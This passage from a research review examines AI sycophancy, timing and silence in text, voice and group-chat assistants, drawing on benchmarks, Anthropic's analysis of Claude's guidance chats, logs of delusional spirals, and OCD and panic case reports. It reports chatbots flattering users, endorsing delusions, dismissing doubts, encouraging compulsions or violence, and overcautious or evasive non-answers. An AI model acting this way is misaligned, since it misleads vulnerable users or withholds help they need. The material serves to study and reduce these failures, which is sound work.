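- **Reply B:** "That must have been painful to say. I can't tell yet whether it was right. What happened before you said it?"

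The next step is to decide which reply is better. Nobody has run these graders on this pair, so the choices in the table are predictions based on the graders' instructions or on earlier results.

| Grader | What it looks for | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | A reply they like, with a slight preference for agreement | A, narrowly |
| Ariel and Laban's deletion test | An adequate answer once the supportive sentences are gone | A |
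| Shi and colleagues' empathy judge | Warmth and attention to the emotion, whether or not the reply is correct | Close to a tie |
| Cheng and colleagues' test of social sycophancy | Validation, indirectness and acceptance of the premise, all counted as faults | A tie |
| Li and colleagues' three conditions | A move towards the user's view that weakens scrutiny | B |
| *TherapyGym* scale | Understanding, collaboration and focus over a whole session | Probably B |

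Replies A and B tie on social sycophancy because the score adds up different faults. Both validate the user's feeling. Reply A also accepts the premise that the user owed the sister nothing, while Reply B avoids giving direct guidance. Each has two faults out of three, so an average would hide the difference the developer cares about. Li and colleagues' rule would separate the replies, because only Reply A moves towards the user's verdict. However, they have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it isn't yet an established grader.

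If the developer chooses B, a common method called direct preference optimisation increases this margin:

M = β[(log p(B) − log p₀(B)) − (log p(A) − log p₀(A))]

Here p is the probability the model in training assigns to a reply, p₀ is the probability before this stage, and β controls how strongly the method responds to changes. The probability of a whole reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Because the two replies open identically, the opening adds the same amount to both halves of the equation and cancels out. If training makes the rest of B twice as likely and the rest of A half as likely, the margin is β × (log 2 + log 2), or about 1.39β, however likely the kind opening has become.

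If B had been cold and A warm, the same calculation would have pushed the model towards coldness as well as doubt. Making both equally warm removes that direct pressure, but the model may still become colder, since training on one sentence can affect others. The developer would still have to test the finished model's tone.

The model also can't learn when to hold back from one pair. If every example favours "I can't tell yet", the model may learn to say that whatever the user describes. The developer would need a second pair in which the user describes years of threats from the sister, and the preferred reply says plainly that cutting off contact was reasonable. In a third, the user could admit that the sister only forgot a birthday, and the preferred reply would gently disagree with cutting her off.

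The graders also disagree because they assume different things about the user. One assumes the user wants a verdict, another that they want comfort, and a third that they could use help thinking. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions* (2026) explores having a model state such assumptions. For the sister message, the model might write, "I'm assuming she did something serious and that you want support." A developer could then see whether the approval came from a guess about the sister or about what the user wanted to hear. The stated assumption may not be what produced the reply, so the developer would have to change it and check whether the reply changes too.

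### How restraint can go wrong

A model can become blunt even when it is told to be kind. Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to acknowledge feelings briefly on sensitive subjects and to avoid unnecessary warmth elsewhere. Its counselling replies scored 3.35 for empathy, lower than the 3.67 under a prompt that banned emotional language altogether. The researchers suggest that the model applied the warning about unnecessary warmth too broadly. A user who has just cut ties with a sister could receive a sound objection from such a model and feel dismissed.

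Endless questions are a subtler failure, because each one can look like good practice. The *TherapyGym* reward has no separate cost for asking again, although the score for pacing may discourage it. Reducing validation alone could also push a model towards vagueness. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the three finished models avoided direct guidance in 88 to 94% of their replies to requests for advice, compared with 19% for people. If the user answers "What happened before you said it?" with a full account of the quarrel, the assistant should usually have something to say about it. Training should therefore include what comes after the question, with examples in which the assistant finally gives a view. (Training a model to say nothing at all requires a system in which silence is possible.)

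Refusal can make a model look less sycophantic than it is. Yang and colleagues had models judge Reddit quarrels and counted any answer without a readable verdict as non-sycophantic. One SmolLM3 checkpoint never gave a readable verdict, so it scored zero for sycophancy. The finished SmolLM3 gave none on 17% of the posts. A developer who rewarded low scores on this test could end up with a model that avoids judging anything. Shi and colleagues saw a related problem when they added emotional sentences to medical questions. Llama sometimes directed people to crisis support without answering, and its accuracy on one test fell from 43% to 29%.

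The most serious failure may be applying restraint to everyone. Shi and colleagues set each example's tone by its source dataset, so their method didn't teach the model to distinguish two people asking about the same subject, such as one who has escaped an abusive sister and one who lost their temper over a birthday. In the clinicians' ratings of *TherapyGym*, the model failed to address abuse at a rate of 0.2 both before and after training, though its other skills improved greatly. A developer who looked only at the average score could easily miss this.

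## Systems that can choose not to speak

An ordinary chat assistant has to write something every turn, even if its developers have trained it well to withhold agreement. Some voice assistants and group-chat agents can now choose to say nothing, and researchers have begun to test how they use this option.

### Replying after every pause

Until recently, most voice assistants didn't choose when to speak. A small program listened for speech and, after a set time without any, ended the user's turn and prompted the language model to reply. Such a system could mistake even a brief pause for the end of a turn, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* acknowledges, so it might reply to someone who was still searching for a word. But if the program waits too long, the assistant feels sluggish, as Uberti and Malkani explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live*.

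*Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) used recordings of a museum robot and of ChatGPT's voice mode in French homes to study how people cope with these systems. Both systems tended to answer any speech they detected, even an "uh huh". People adapted by planning their talk around the machine, and sometimes used gestures it couldn't detect to communicate without triggering a response. The paper also cites research on people with dementia, who were frustrated that their short pauses in mid-sentence often triggered a voice assistant. Such systems would not have given the Belgian patient the almost 12 seconds of silence she had before saying she was sad.

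OpenAI replaced this design in July 2026 with GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening or pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), the company says users can now pause without the model cutting them off.

### Silence as a prediction

A full-duplex model produces output all the time, so it needs an output that means "no word now". Moshi, an open model, picks one text token every 80 milliseconds. While it listens, it mostly picks a padding token, which adds no speech. The more probable a word becomes compared with padding, the more likely the model is to start talking. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some newer models have special tokens for decisions such as staying silent or producing a backchannel.

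*DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) describes a system whose decisions are easier to follow because its language model works entirely in text. Every 0.6 seconds, a speech recogniser sends the model the user's latest words, or a "no voice" token if it has heard nothing. The model must respond to every chunk, and a speech synthesiser reads out any words the model produces. The table shows how DuplexCascade might handle the sister message, spoken aloud with a pause in the middle. The exchange is invented, but it uses the system's actual tokens.

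| Time | What reaches the model | Token it picks | What the user hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | "I told my" | "User is speaking" | Nothing |
| 1.2 s | "sister she is" | "User is speaking" | Nothing |
| 1.8 s | "dead to me" | "System backchannel" | A recorded murmur |
| 2.4 s | "No voice" | "User is speaking" | Nothing |
| 3.0 s | "No voice" | "User is speaking" | Nothing |
| 3.6 s | "I was right" | "User is speaking" | Nothing |
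| 4.2 s | "wasn't I" | "User finish speaking", then the words of a reply | "What happened before you said it?" |
| After the reply | "No voice" | "User is thinking" | Nothing |

Two more tokens apply while the system is talking. One makes it stop when the user interrupts, and the other makes it continue when the user only murmurs.

The model uses the "user is thinking" token only for silence after a reply. It gives the pause before "I was right" the "user is speaking" token, even though the user may well be thinking. The model did not learn either token from people who were thinking, because the researchers made its training data by cutting 50,000 written conversations into chunks and inserting silences at random. Silences within the user's turn lasted one to five chunks, and those after a reply lasted one to 20. Each chunk is 0.6 seconds, so the longest silences were 3 seconds and 12 seconds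 respectively. The model was therefore trained to wait through a user's pauses only up to 3 seconds, the length at which therapy researchers start to count them as silence.

Its murmurs have little to do with what the user said, either. Another language model marked places in the written messages where a backchannel would be appropriate, and the finished system plays a random clip. *CharDuplex* (2026) sets stricter rules for placing backchannels in training conversations. They mustn't answer a question, contradict the speaker, endorse unsafe content or interrupt an unfinished thought. But the suggested forms include "Uh-huh", "Yeah" and "Right", and "Right" could easily sound like agreement after "she is dead to me".

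### Patience costs speed

The most common test of these systems is Full-Duplex-Bench. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) explains that one of the benchmark's tasks checks whether a model stays silent when the user pauses mid-turn. DuplexCascade without backchannels started talking in 6% of artificial pauses and 22% of pauses from recorded conversations, while Moshi did so in at least 98% of both. But DuplexCascade took 1.7 seconds to reply after the user finished, compared with Moshi's 0.3, and in 17% of cases it didn't take its turn.

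The version that can murmur replied in 0.6 seconds but started talking during 34% of artificial pauses and 46% of recorded ones. Learning to murmur may have made the model more likely to speak in general, though the researchers didn't investigate the cause.

*Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found the same trade-off in a different kind of model. Training on fast-paced conversations made the model reply sooner but handle pauses worse, because it learned to react to silence. Without those conversations, it waited for better evidence from the words before replying. The system in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) spoke in 17% of artificial pauses, compared with 58% for the next-best open system, but responded more slowly than some rivals.

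A delay of 1.7 seconds is irritating to someone asking about the weather. It matters less in a conversation about a sister, because counsellors often pause for about that long. Jiang and colleagues timed counsellors' pauses before adding pauses to a text chatbot, and most lasted one to three seconds. A developer could therefore choose a slower setting for personal conversations, if the system could identify them.

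### Speaking when asked, not when needed

A good listener waits through pauses but also speaks up when something the other person says calls for it. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 monologues on everyday topics, most of them about 50 seconds long. Each had ten versions that differed in only one passage, which might contain something such as a direct question to the model, a false claim or a plan to do something dangerous. Synthetic voices read the monologues with almost no gaps between words, so that a model could not just react to a pause. One version added 1.5 seconds of silence.

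The table shows how often five of the models started to speak within four seconds of the passage.

| Model | Neutral remark | Direct question | False claim | Danger | 1.5 s of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 10% | 34% | 7% | 16% | 83% |
| Moshi | 7% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| VoiceChat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42% | 35% | 41% | 42% | 68% |

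For every model except Moshi, silence was the strongest cue. False claims and dangers made little difference. Telling Moshi or PersonaPlex beforehand to interrupt if the speaker said something wrong or unsafe hardly helped.

Moshi and PersonaPlex then had ten seconds of silence in which to respond. PersonaPlex spoke nearly every time, but only 15% of its replies to false claims challenged the claim, and only 7% of its replies to dangers contained a warning. Moshi's figures were 14% and 4%. Many of the other replies to false claims accepted the claim. A chance to speak therefore didn't stop these models from agreeing too readily.

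The silence followed a complete sentence, so replying then wasn't necessarily rude. The false claims were also about facts, and a model might respond differently to an unfair account of a quarrel. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models failed to detect the problems or detected them but didn't mention them. Either way, if a user said of a sister "she is dead to me" and then paused, the pause would probably trigger a reply, regardless of what the sister had done.

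### Reward training that broke the silence

Rewards can improve a model's timing, but the training may also change behaviour that the reward was not meant to affect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, wanted models to stop talking when a user interrupts and to carry on when the user only gives a backchannel, such as "uh-huh". They first had the model produce 16 versions of what happens after the user's remark and, as in *TherapyGym*, made the better ones more likely. A version earned a reward if the model stopped within two seconds of an interruption or kept talking through a backchannel. But the training affected every decision in a version, including some that the reward did not measure, such as when to start talking again after a silence.

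To test the effect of training, a user asked one question and then said nothing for 100 seconds. Before training, the model Lychee-FD broke the silence in one of 40 such conversations. Afterwards, it did so in all 40, starting three new turns on average and talking for about 46 seconds. In one conversation, it repeated an offer of further help nine times. Across all 40, 42% of its new turns responded to something the user had never said, for example with "That's wonderful to hear!"

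One check-in during a long silence might have been welcome, but no conversation had just one. When the researchers applied the reward only to decisions made while the model was talking, Lychee-FD stayed quiet in every conversation. Reward training isn't the only possible cause of the excess talking, since another model, BayLing-Duplex, talked for an average of 69 of the 100 seconds before any of this training.

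Their alternative method doesn't estimate the chance of stopping from 16 samples. It calculates that chance from the model's own probabilities:

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Here S is the probability that the model stops at some point within the two seconds, and p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities that it stops at each decision, given that it hasn't already stopped. If the probabilities at three decisions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, S is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.72. Training raises S after an interruption and lowers it after a backchannel. The model can learn from S even when all 16 samples would have failed in the same way.

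With this method, Lychee-FD stopped talking for 96% of interruptions, up from 85%, and wrongly stopped for 13% of backchannels, down from 51%. It never spoke during the long silence. The method also trained the model directly on when to begin its reply, so the calculation may not account for all of the improvement.

### Silence as a fault

A quiet model may also have broken down. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) played recorded speech to five full-duplex models for up to an hour. They defined prolonged silence as fewer than three words a minute for two minutes in a row. Moshi fell into prolonged silence in all 40 of its runs and PersonaPlex in 85%, and every run of both models eventually produced gibberish. In one example, the model was repeating itself after six minutes, silent after nine and talking nonsense after 13.

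The two models still fell silent in 70 to 88% of sessions when the researchers replaced the recordings with a simulated partner who reacted. With recordings alone, a model that says little might just be listening, since a recorded speaker can't react.

Kim and colleagues traced much of the problem to memory. Both models keep only about the last four minutes of a conversation in memory. When it fills, they discard the first entry, which they computed with nothing before it. Such an entry was apparently always present in training. A larger memory delayed the silence roughly in proportion to its size, and preserving only that entry prevented gibberish in every run.

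A second repair discouraged recently used words and nudged the model to speak after a long silence. With both repairs, prolonged silence with the recordings fell to 7.5% of Moshi's runs and 47.5% of PersonaPlex's. Most of PersonaPlex's remaining silences ended within another minute, but a user could still wait about three minutes for an answer.

### Joining a group chat

A text assistant can also stay silent in a conversation among several people. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that a message in a group chat is complete once someone posts it, so the agent has to decide whether to contribute at all rather than detect the end of a turn.

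Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, trained models to make this decision using 16,000 group conversations that a language model wrote. After each human message, the AI agent in the conversation either contributes or produces a greater-than sign, which stands for silence. In one version of the training task, the model writes its contribution whenever it decides to speak. In the other, it only chooses between a "speak" token and a "silent" token.

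| Model and task | Spoke when it should have been silent | Missed a turn when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models, writing the reply | 0.6–0.9% | 74–79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training, choosing a token | 73% | 13% |
| The same model after fine-tuning, choosing a token | 4% | 52% |
| The same model after reward training, choosing a token | 20–23% | 19–22% |

Fine-tuning turned a model that interrupted constantly into one that spoke too rarely, and reward training made it speak more often again. The reward training used only the token task, so it doesn't show whether the quietest models, which missed 74 to 79% of their turns, would improve as much.

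Silence was the right choice in 87% of the test turns, so the last row is less balanced than it looks. In 100 typical turns, the fine-tuned model would miss about seven useful contributions and interrupt about four times. After the boldest version of the reward training, it would miss only two or three but interrupt about 20 times.

Interruptions increased even though the reward included an extra penalty for them. Nama and colleagues attribute this partly to the training examples, because speaking was the correct choice in half of them. They had balanced the examples this way because the model otherwise learned to always stay silent. They suggest adjusting how probable the "speak" token must be before the model speaks, which would let a developer choose a point between frequent interruption and constant silence without retraining.

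### Whose silence is it?

These results show that developers can train a model's timing, at least in part. But the models learn when people tend to speak, or when characters do in scripts written by other models. In *When2Speak*, the agent speaks to correct a fact, define a concept, provide data, identify a source or draw a discussion together, and stays silent when it has nothing useful of this kind to add. A therapist, by contrast, may keep back a good observation because the client is about to reach it alone.

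*DuplexAct* comes closer to testing that kind of restraint, with 4,691 test cases that treat waiting, backchannelling and ignoring irrelevant speech as different actions. A model has to stay silent while the user pauses, then give a reply that takes account of the whole conversation. Dong and colleagues found that performance across 14 models was weak on these replies, so a model can time a silence well without having followed what the person was saying. But the cases come from casual conversations, meetings, customer service and interviews, and the test doesn't measure whether waiting helped the speaker. In Fenner's recordings, it didn't always help.

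Other tests treat silence as a failure. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a simulated customer checks twice whether a silent agent is still there, then gets annoyed and hangs up. That is reasonable for someone who wants an account problem fixed, but a developer who tuned a companion app on such a test would train it to fill every silence.

If leaving someone without a needed reply is C times as bad as interrupting them needlessly, a system should speak when the probability that the person needs a reply exceeds 1/(1 + C). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If silence would be nine times as bad, as it might be for someone hinting at suicide, the threshold is 10%. The user who is slowly working out why they broke with their sister might need a threshold well above 50%, so a single threshold would not suit both people.

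To estimate that probability, a model would need examples labelled by how the silence affected the person. Researchers could collect them by interviewing users about their silences, as Levitt did with therapy clients, and also asking whether they had wanted the assistant to speak.

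## What chat logs, forum posts and case reports show

No one has yet collected conversations labelled by how a chatbot's silence affected the user, but records of what happens when chatbots do answer are growing. Chat logs let researchers count how often a model agrees too readily, though most logs end before the user acts on the reply. Forum posts sometimes include what happened next, but they come only from people who chose to write about it. A case report follows one person closely enough to suggest how a habit forms, but it doesn't show how common the habit is.

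### Asking Claude what to do

The largest count comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The researchers sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%.

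The researchers also used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance chats, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because people ask about relationships so often, that topic accounts for about a third of the sycophantic chats. In some, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

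Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the chats. The researchers checked a small number of its judgements by hand, using chats that users had agreed to share, and acknowledge that it may have misclassified some conversations. Because the grader comes from the same model family, it may also miss cases where another Claude model too readily accepted a one-sided story, such as a user's complaint about a sister. The other 91% of chats aren't necessarily examples of restraint, since many users will have asked for ordinary advice or been right.

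Claude was sycophantic in 18% of chats in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship chats, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic offers these two findings as reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship chats, but the extra pushback can't explain much of that rate by itself. If users push back in six more chats out of every hundred, and sycophancy is nine percentage points more likely in those chats, the overall rate rises by only about half a point. The gap between relationship chats and all guidance chats is 16 points.

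Pushback may have a stronger effect in relationship chats than elsewhere, or the one-sided stories may matter more. Part of the difference between 18% and 9% may also come from the classifier, because Claude can back down only when someone challenges it, so it has one more way to fail in chats with pushback.

### Retraining on invented quarrels

Anthropic then used what it had found to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The method had four steps:

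1. The researchers identified kinds of pushback that tended to draw out sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They built invented requests for relationship advice around these patterns.
3. Claude wrote two responses to each request.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed its constitution, the document in which the company describes how Claude should behave.

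This resembles preference training with a model in place of the human graders. To test the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling, and graded what it wrote next. Prefilling makes it harder for the new model to change course, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation.

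On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Both new models also did better on the other kinds of guidance, although the invented requests were all about relationships.

The researchers say they can't make causal claims about how much the new training data contributed. Many things change from one model to the next, and they had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the invented requests. The choice of test chats may also have favoured the new models. If Opus 4.6 wrote some of the sycophantic replies that got conversations selected, the test would include more of its failures than of its successor's. Since every test began with a conversation that had already gone wrong, the rate in ordinary use may have fallen by more than half or by less.

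One user wanted approval of their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little evidence. Another user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 explained that the messages weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. An assistant could deal with the sister message in the same way, by separating the hurt from the question of who was right.

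Training against agreement can also make a model discouraging. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. That trade-off may be reasonable, but a moralising reply could be worse than a flattering one for someone who has just fallen out with a sister.

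None of these figures shows what users did with the advice. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked instead. In 22% of cases, users mentioned having sought support from other sources, such as family, friends, professionals and websites. Others told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. An assistant that returns a question to these users may leave them with nobody else to ask.

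### Conversations that ended badly

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it, whereas Anthropic's sample covers ordinary users. The researchers found the 19 through a survey and a support organisation, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, one of which is 5,067 messages long. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

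The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, using the previous three messages as context. A code counted if it scored at least 7, or 9 for the most sensitive codes and a few others. To check the results, three of the researchers independently labelled 20 messages per code. The model matched their majority view 78% of the time, but it was much better at some codes than others.

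| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged across users | Messages flagged by the model that most human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, endorsed, validated or reassured the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 38% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Implied or claimed that it was sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |

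The 65% figure covers every kind of affirmation, from "That sounds frightening" to telling someone that they have discovered a new branch of mathematics. The 29% figure is a better measure of harmful agreement because it covers only messages that treat something impossible or wildly implausible as true. The human check was small, but it suggests that the model flagged far too many messages for grand significance and restatement.

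Moore and colleagues combine six codes into a measure of sycophancy and report that it applied to more than 70% of chatbot messages, or more than 80% according to their introduction. One of the six is restatement, so a careful empathic reflection would have raised the score. But restatement can still be a problem. In an example from the codebook, a user described a magnetic energy system, and the chatbot summarised it as storing energy "in a stable plasma arc". The summary contains no praise, but it treats the invention as real. Reflecting how excited or frightened the user is would show the same attention without supporting the idea.

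The 65% and Anthropic's 9% don't show which chatbot is more sycophantic, because Anthropic counted conversations with excessive agreement, while Moore and colleagues counted individual messages with any affirmation. Moore and colleagues also had no logs from people who came to no harm, so their study can't show whether the chatbots affirmed these users more than they affirm other users.

The logs don't show whether the chatbot led the user or the reverse. Conversations tended to continue for longer after the chatbot gave the user's ideas grand significance. Such claims may have kept people talking, but people absorbed in a theory would probably have gone on anyway and given the chatbot more to agree with. The evidence supports little more than Moore's statement, in Dupré's news report *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026), that chatbots "seem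 to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

One log contains a clearer failure. A user discussing whether the AI was sentient brought up articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested it was not, and the chatbot dismissed them. The user had already raised the doubts, so the chatbot didn't need a tactful way to introduce them and only had to avoid dismissing them.

In the logs, the chatbot also sometimes validated users without challenging them. The researchers confirmed by hand that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Within its next few messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it validated the user's feelings in 60% of cases but discouraged violence in only 17%. Linehan's therapists would also validate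 the anger, but they would oppose any plan to act on it.

Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot encouraged violence after a third of these messages. That figure is uncertain, because another passage in the paper puts it at 17%, and when human raters checked ten messages that the model had flagged as encouraging violence, they agreed on only three. The crises were also concentrated in a few logs. Three users sent five or more of the messages about suicide, and two sent five or more of those about violence.

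In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through such a spiral. Many people took part in both the interview study and the chat-log study, and according to Moore and colleagues, their accounts match the logs. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built DelusionEval, a test that gives a model context from real transcripts of people who reported harm and assesses how it responds to the next message. Like Anthropic's stress test, it can show whether a model would change course, but not whether the person would have followed.

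### Reassurance at any hour

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they have caught a disease may be mistaken about the risk without being deluded. Exposure therapists worry that comforting answers encourage more such questions. Until recently, mostly relatives and friends gave those answers.

*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) looked for signs that chatbots are taking over this role. Barkhuff, who has lived experience of OCD, searched a Reddit forum about the condition for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and analysed 100 posts, most of them from 2025. Thirty-one described compulsions that involved AI. People asked the chatbot for reassurance, confessed things they felt guilty about, or had it make decisions for them.

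Several posters had turned to a chatbot to spare other people. One had stopped annoying their friends with questions and now sent their OCD thoughts to ChatGPT instead. Without the questions, the friends had lost a sign that something was wrong, and the poster suspected they thought the poster was better. Another poster found ChatGPT harder to give up than a search engine because it went into the specifics of their worry. Zaboski and colleagues expected this close fit to remove therapeutic friction. Some people got reassurance without seeking it, from the AI answers that now appear above search results.

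Two posts describe opposite responses from AI systems. One user, stuck in a loop of worry, reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions. Another said that an AI system had encouraged them to carry out compulsions. Barkhuff takes the two posts as evidence that AI systems are inconsistent. The first is a rare report of a general chatbot doing roughly what an exposure therapist would recommend, but it is unclear from the post whether the user felt relieved, got angry or kept seeking reassurance, as most of the people Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed did.

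Other posts show why flatly refusing reassurance could be risky. One person hated AI but had asked it for reassurance during a spiral because they feared they might otherwise hurt themselves. Another insisted that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. That person may have been describing the short-lived relief that clinicians warn about, but one post isn't enough to tell.

Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline to answer questions a user keeps repeating, or pause conversations that have lasted for hours. Repetition is a sensible thing to look for, but users could easily evade such a rule by rephrasing the question or opening a new chat.

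The posts can show that these experiences occur, but not how often. People who are content with a chatbot's reassurance have less reason to write about it, and those who don't recognise it as reassurance wouldn't describe it that way. Barkhuff also coded the posts alone, took the most relevant search results instead of a random sample, and reworded every quotation to protect the posters.

### When bluntness becomes reassurance

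Chatbots can cause trouble even when users ask them to be less agreeable. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s who asked one to be harsher. "Hailey" had generalised anxiety disorder and depression, both fairly well controlled, and had always tended to doubt her own judgement. She began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers.

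Over the next two years, she came to use it whenever she felt uncertain. She had it draft about 90% of her professional emails, then asked whether they sounded aggressive, changed them and asked, "How about now?" She uploaded messages from a man she was dating to find out whether he was losing interest. While waiting to hear from graduate schools, she asked it to predict whether she would get in. Asking distressed her more, but she found it hard to stop. When little in her life was uncertain, she could go for days without it.

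Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter. She told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" ChatGPT began some replies by warning her that they would be hard to read. She found these more believable, but still asked whether the chatbot was only trying to please her. A blunt answer, like a kind one, can reassure an anxious person, because it makes them feel that they now know the worst.

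Armstrong suggests that Hailey's habit of asking ChatGPT grew because nothing interrupted it. Friends would have noticed that their answers weren't helping, or got tired. Hailey brought it up in therapy after noticing that she was losing confidence. She used to write essays in a few hours and now stared at the screen. When asked whether she had lost the ability or only the confidence, she thought about it and decided it was mostly confidence. The question made her consult her own judgement, which she had stopped doing with ChatGPT.

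Armstrong describes one patient seen in routine care, used no standard measures, and doesn't claim that ChatGPT caused the decline. A breakup and a round of applications could shake anyone's confidence and also send them to a chatbot more often. Researchers could follow up on this case by testing whether making a model agree less changes how often anxious users come back to ask again.

### Helping someone stop checking

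*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) contains a much fuller record of one person. Pan, the first author, has panic disorder and studied his own use of ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2026. He used chats, diaries, health records and conversations with people who knew him to reconstruct 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms, 31 of which involved ChatGPT. He also coded 792 of ChatGPT's replies by their main purpose. The most common purpose was explaining a symptom (207 replies). Another 155 replies assessed whether he needed outside help, 114 reassured him, and 97 tried to interrupt his checking.

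In one episode, he reported dizziness and a blood pressure of 150/90, and said he was afraid he might suddenly die. ChatGPT answered that the number alone didn't indicate an emergency. He measured again and got nearly 160. ChatGPT advised him not to take another reading just to see it fall, because he was starting to use the monitor to confirm that he was safe. He apparently kept measuring, since half an hour later he wrote that it was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT responded to the word "finally" and told him to stop there. He then revealed that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour.

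ChatGPT proposed a rule that the user should stop measuring now, follow his doctor's advice about when to measure in future, and seek urgent care for new or worsening warning symptoms. This combines restraint with a way to get help, so he isn't left alone with the fear. But the chat ends there, and Pan and colleagues don't know whether he stopped. He eventually felt better without medication, but the normal reading came before ChatGPT proposed the rule, so the rule may have had little to do with his relief.

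A rule for when to stop checking can also become something else to check. In January 2026, he asked about his blood pressure after starting a new medication. ChatGPT sensibly told him he could stop monitoring if his readings stayed within certain limits for the next 48 to 72 hours. He immediately sought reassurance, asking whether his blood pressure was stable now. Despite having just given him a rule for stopping, ChatGPT said that it was and gave him another set of criteria.

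Some answers seemed to have a lasting benefit. When numb hands and feet made him fear a stroke, ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause tingling on both sides. He was calmer when he felt the same sensation later, and he doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. An explanation that someone can reuse may be closer to teaching than to reassurance. However, in the same conversation ChatGPT also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which current first-aid guidance advises against.

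Pan and colleagues propose that chatbots aim for "closure", meaning that they help a person stop checking their body or asking for reassurance. They recommend that the person's clinician, not the chatbot, set any limits on monitoring, and that replies not routinely end by asking for another symptom or reading. The second recommendation complicates the case for open questions. Asking "What happened before you said it?" may help someone think about a quarrel, but a panicking person who is asked "How does your chest feel now?" will start checking for danger again.

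Closure could also go wrong if it persuaded someone with a heart condition to ignore a real symptom. Pan's psychiatrist said that clinicians should consider a patient's age, existing illnesses and heart risk before recommending this kind of support more widely. Pan and colleagues would therefore judge a system by whether checking stopped or resumed and whether the system delayed necessary care. A count of replies can't show any of this. They haven't tested the proposal, and their evidence comes from one well-informed user with a counsellor, a psychiatrist and his own monitoring devices. He also did all the coding, and the underlying models changed several times.

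When he kept looking at his heart rate, his friends and family encouraged him to take off his watch and talked to him about other things. They could sometimes see or hear him checking, but ChatGPT had no information about the 30 readings until he mentioned them in the chat.

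## What a chat product permits

A therapist, like Pan's friends and family, can notice what a person is doing without being told, and has other advantages that make silence safer. A text assistant lacks most of these advantages. Companies that build assistants also have technical and commercial reasons to keep them talking, and in a few situations company rules or laws require assistants to respond.

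### What a therapist's silence depends on

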